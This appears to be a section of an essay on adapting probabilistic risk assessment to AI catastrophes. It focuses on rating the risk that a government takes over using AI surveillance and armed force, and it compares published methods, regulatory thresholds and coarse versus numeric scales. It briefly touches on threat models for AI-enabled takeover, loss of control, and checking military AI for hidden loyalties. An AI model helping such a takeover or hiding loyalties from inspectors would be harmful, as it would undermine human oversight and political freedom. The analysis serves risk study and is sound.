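Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. It became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to work out how likely a chain of faults is to damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors.

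The assessors first list the system's features: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine one feature at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. Then they write out a pathway from the feature to the harm. They can work forwards from a capability or backwards from a disaster, and using both directions helps them find pathways they would otherwise miss.

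Next they estimate the steps. A simple version multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. For illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that a model can pick out likely protest organisers from phone and camera data, a 30% chance that a government uses it for this, and a 10% chance that such use ends with the opposition outlawed:

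0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.4%

Test results can inform individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor would consider how closely the test resembled real use, then record the result as partial evidence for the misuse step. The log must also record the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. A later reader who disagrees with the 2.4% can then trace the disagreement to a particular step.

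The result goes into a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, political disorder and other harms. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. This scale separates rare disasters very well. For example, it distinguishes a 1-in-2,000 chance from a 1-in-20,000 chance, while the UK register puts both in its lowest band. But the scale's top likelihood band runs from 10% to 100%, which includes the wiki's entire 15–35% range. Using that band, the programme that costs 25 units would be worth anything from 10 to 100 units, and the decision would be even less clear than before.

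The spreadsheet then converts each pair of bands into a single risk level from 0 to 9. This is another risk matrix, so it can also rank risks backwards. An 11% chance of 4 million deaths gets level 9, while a 9% chance of 450 million deaths gets level 8, although its expected death toll is about ninety times as high. The logged estimates are therefore a better basis for setting priorities than the risk levels.

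Wisakanto and colleagues also take the highest estimate wherever assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning. This guards against complacency, but the highest of ten estimates is usually above the highest of three, so a larger team tends to report a larger risk. The result is therefore more useful as a warning than as an input to a cost calculation.

This method only partly suits structural risks. It traces how harm spreads through institutions, and its summary lists "governance breakdown" among six broad dangers, but it assesses one AI system or product line at a time. Suppose any of five interchangeable models could run a police state's surveillance, so withdrawing one would change nothing. An assessor who attributes the full harm to each model counts it five times, while one who attributes to each model only the difference it makes counts no harm at all.

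The second mistake is a real possibility because AI companies increasingly measure "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the baseline may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every assessment can be reassuring while the total danger keeps rising.

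### Pathways without numbers, and numbers with conditions

A pathway can be useful even without probabilities. Chin maps each of six catastrophic risks from a hazard through an event to a consequence, then marks where people could intervene. Two of the risks are structural. In one of these, gradual loss of control, the hazard is capable AI, the event is AI displacing human workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Chin points out that most people want capable AI, so it is hard to intervene at the start of this pathway. Most safeguards would have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

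In the other structural pathway, an AI race leads to war. The hazard is a destabilised world, and the entry for the event is that almost anything could trigger the war. Some wars do start this way, but a forecaster can't estimate the likelihood of an unspecified event, so the likelihood column remains empty. The pathway does show that the useful measures are diplomatic.

Chin also mentions AI-enabled surveillance by authoritarian governments, but groups it with weapons misuse as a deliberate act with a fairly direct path to harm. The wiki classes the takeover entry as structural. This classification affects how people respond to the risk. Chin's suggested measures for deliberate misuse include checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious users, which would do little about a general fall in the cost of repression.

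Martin does give numbers, but they are conditional. He first describes a baseline world ten to twenty years ahead, in which AI has automated much of the economy, regulation is haphazard and the leading military powers have large arsenals of autonomous weapons. He then scores how plausible each scenario is in that world, from 1 to 10, and separately scores severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe if the scenario happens. Here are five of them:

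| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| China conquers the world with a large lead in AI | 2 | 6 |
| A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and AI propaganda | 3 | 5 |
| Emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Unreliable AI spreads everywhere and institutions decay | 7 | 2 |
| Terrorists gain cheap, AI-designed weapons | 5 | 8 |

Martin says his scores, which aren't percentages, rest on intuition and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more research. They cover structural risks, including institutional decay without a malicious actor. All three totalitarian scenarios in the table get low plausibility scores, even though he assumes AI has already transformed the world. He argues that totalitarian states have been rare, that each scenario needs many things to go right for the would-be rulers, and that nobody has come close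 to ruling the whole world. He finds milder increases in authoritarianism much more plausible.

Stating the condition lets people with different views of AI progress use the same rating. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance in the baseline world and almost none outside it. A reader who thinks the baseline has a 60% chance of arriving gets 6% overall, and one who thinks it has a 90% chance gets 9%. If they compare their estimates, they can see that they disagree about technology but not politics. The danger is that someone will copy the 10% into a register without the condition.

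### Rating the evidence

The risk researcher Terje Aven argues that a probability should come with a separate rating for the strength of the knowledge behind it. In the scheme he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree and the phenomenon is well understood. It is weak if it clearly fails any one of these criteria, and moderate otherwise. Engineers have mostly applied such ratings to industrial hazards, but the four criteria don't exclude structural risks.

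On these criteria, knowledge about an AI takeover is weak because it fails on both data and agreement. Experts seem to know this. In a 2019 survey that Martin's report builds on, researchers who estimated the chances of different AI catastrophes reported a median confidence of 2 out of 7 in their own estimates. But nearly every AI catastrophe would get the same "weak" rating, so readers would learn as little from it as from a column of "mediums". Rating each step of a pathway separately is more informative. There is good evidence that governments already use AI for surveillance, some evidence about how coups succeed, and almost none about how long an AI-backed regime would last.

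*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which Chin and Wisakanto both co-wrote, lists three unresolved problems in estimating severity and likelihood:

- Risk models need to cover enough pathways and show how they interact, although some of the risks have hardly any history.
- Nobody has a settled way to combine different kinds of evidence, such as tests of a model, records of how people use it, incident reports, and studies of how much it helps someone do harm.
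- An estimate has to be simple enough to use without hiding its uncertainty or the variety of ways the harm could happen.

Quantitative work has advanced most where the harm is familiar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a method by Murray and colleagues that splits a scenario into steps, estimates each step without AI, and then uses test results to estimate how much AI changes it. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber attacks. Cyber attacks happen constantly, so there is data to support the estimates without AI, but no such data exists for a worldwide dictatorship.

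### Thresholds that depend on the estimates

Some industries must estimate probabilities because the law sets limits on them. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators have to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. In American aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed limits and requires operators to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Operators therefore still need to estimate how much risk each measure removes.

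A limit like this can make a coarse rating sufficient. Suppose "medium" for the takeover means 15–35% over 25 years, or roughly 0.65–1.7% a year. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors just met the American limit for a large release, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 0.04% a year. Even the bottom of the "medium" band is about 16 times that, for a much worse harm. Anyone who accepted the band could conclude that the risk was far above what nuclear regulators tolerate, without knowing where in the band it fell.

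Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments generally decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for example, can lose its licence. But no company or ministry applies for a licence that covers the risk of a worldwide dictatorship, so nobody has to show that this risk is below any limit.

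AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a weapon, and use them as a stand-in for risk. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is easier than testing an estimate of the probability of disaster. But thresholds are a poor fit for the takeover entry, because no test of a model can show whether a country's courts would stop a president who misused the model.

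The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to estimate the most serious risks and compare them with acceptance criteria. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the estimate can be a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, but it can also be a word such as "moderate", or a matrix cell that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Chin lists the code's four types of risk as cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code would cover a government takeover only where it overlapped with one of those.

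The code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail. This is simple with numbers. If a company estimates a risk at 6% and doubles the estimate as a margin, the result is 12%, which exceeds a limit of 10%. An ordinal scale doesn't define how far apart its levels are, so a company that rates a risk "moderate" can add a margin only by raising the rating a whole level, and it can't tell whether that is too much or too little.

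### The takeover entry, rewritten

A fuller entry for the takeover could look like this. Every number in it is illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | One government or allied group controls countries with over half of the world's people, has allowed no competitive national election there for three years, and relies on AI for most of its surveillance or armed force |
| Time horizon | Start of 2027 to end of 2050 |
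| Assumptions | Present laws and ordinary political resistance continue; no new global treaty on AI |
| Probability | 4%, with a 90% range of 1–10% |
| Severity if it happens | 30% chance that it lasts under 10 years, 50% for 10 to 100 years, 20% for longer |
| Main route | AI can replace most soldiers and police (60%), one group gains control of such a force in a major power (25%), and it extends its rule to over half of the world's people (20%): 3% in all, plus 1% for other routes |
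| Strength of knowledge | Moderate for the first step, weak for the other two and for how long the regime would last |
| Signs that would raise the estimate | A major power puts armed AI systems under one official's command; a legislature loses the right to inspect them; one country gains a long lead in AI weapons |
| Signs that would lower it | Several major powers let independent inspectors check military AI for hidden loyalties; rival countries stay level |

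With the severity row, raters don't have to decide in advance whether "takeover" means a permanent one. The chance of a regime that lasts over a century is 20% of 4%, or 0.8%, and a reader who cares mostly about permanence can use that figure. On the wiki's sample scale, the event as a whole would be catastrophic with a likelihood below medium. The wiki's rating could still be right, since another rater could defend much higher numbers, but the two raters could now find the step where they disagree.

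The signs can change the estimate. If a major power did put its armed AI systems under one official, a rater might double the probability of the second step from 25% to 50%, which would raise the main route to 6% and the total to 7%. The obvious signs can mislead, however. Chin recounts the fall of Chile's democracy in 1973, when the army overthrew Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its vote from 36% to 44%. Someone who followed the election results would have missed the danger, because it came from army officers and the results didn't measure their loyalty. Most of the signs in the table therefore concern who commands the weapons and who may inspect them.

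The new entry also changes the decision at the start of this section. If the probability is 1–10%, cutting it by a tenth reduces the expected loss from a 1,000-unit event by 1 to 10 units, so the programme that costs 10 no longer looks worthwhile. But the rewritten event is far worse than the fall of one democracy. If the loss would be 10,000 units, the same programme reduces the expected loss by 10 to 100 units and is worthwhile across almost the whole range. The original entry could have led to either mistake, because its likelihood and severity might have come from different events.

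Judges could still argue over whether a regime "relies on" AI under this definition. The definition also leaves out a world in which nobody seizes power but elections gradually stop mattering, which would need its own entry.

### The case for coarse scales

The wiki's register has 62 entries. If a label takes half an hour and a full assessment takes 200 hours (both guesses), labelling every entry would take 31 hours and assessing every entry would take 12,400, or about seven years of one person's work. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that their method can take too many resources for small organisations or urgent decisions, and they offer lighter versions. They also prefer broad coverage to depth, because "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Roughly rating all 62 entries may well prevent more harm than assessing three of them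 superbly and leaving the rest blank.

Coarse scales also work well in meetings. Ten people can sort a list of risks into three categories in an afternoon, even if some of them would refuse to give a percentage. They can agree on a rating while disagreeing about the likelihood, if one person's "medium" is 5% and another's is 40%. But the sorting shows which entries people argue about, and those are good candidates for more work.

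The most serious argument for coarse ratings is that they are more honest. If nobody knows whether a takeover has a 3% or a 12% chance, writing "7.4%" implies knowledge that nobody has, and readers may trust the figure too much. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands partly for this reason. They add that for the very worst catastrophes, even a rough probability well below 1% can be enough to justify action. The decision test supports this point. If the loss were a million units, the programme that costs 25 would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.025%, and hardly anyone would need a finer estimate to approve it.

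That argument doesn't hold when money is short. If twenty programmes pass the test and the budget covers five, someone has to rank them, and twenty entries marked "catastrophic, medium" give no basis for a ranking.

Using numbers also doesn't require false precision. With a range like "1–10%", a rater can show that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, yet still rule out 40%, which a bare "medium" doesn't. The Delphi panel's percentages were similarly uncertain, but readers could see how far apart the estimates were and argue with them. A range can still mislead if the rater makes it too narrow, or if someone copies only the midpoint into a spreadsheet. Both mistakes are easier to spot than a disagreement about what "medium" means.

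A team without time for a full assessment can still write the event, the period and a range next to the label. This takes a few more minutes per entry and is enough to run the decision test. The team can then save the 200-hour assessments for entries where the break-even point falls inside the range and the programme costs enough for a mistake to matter.
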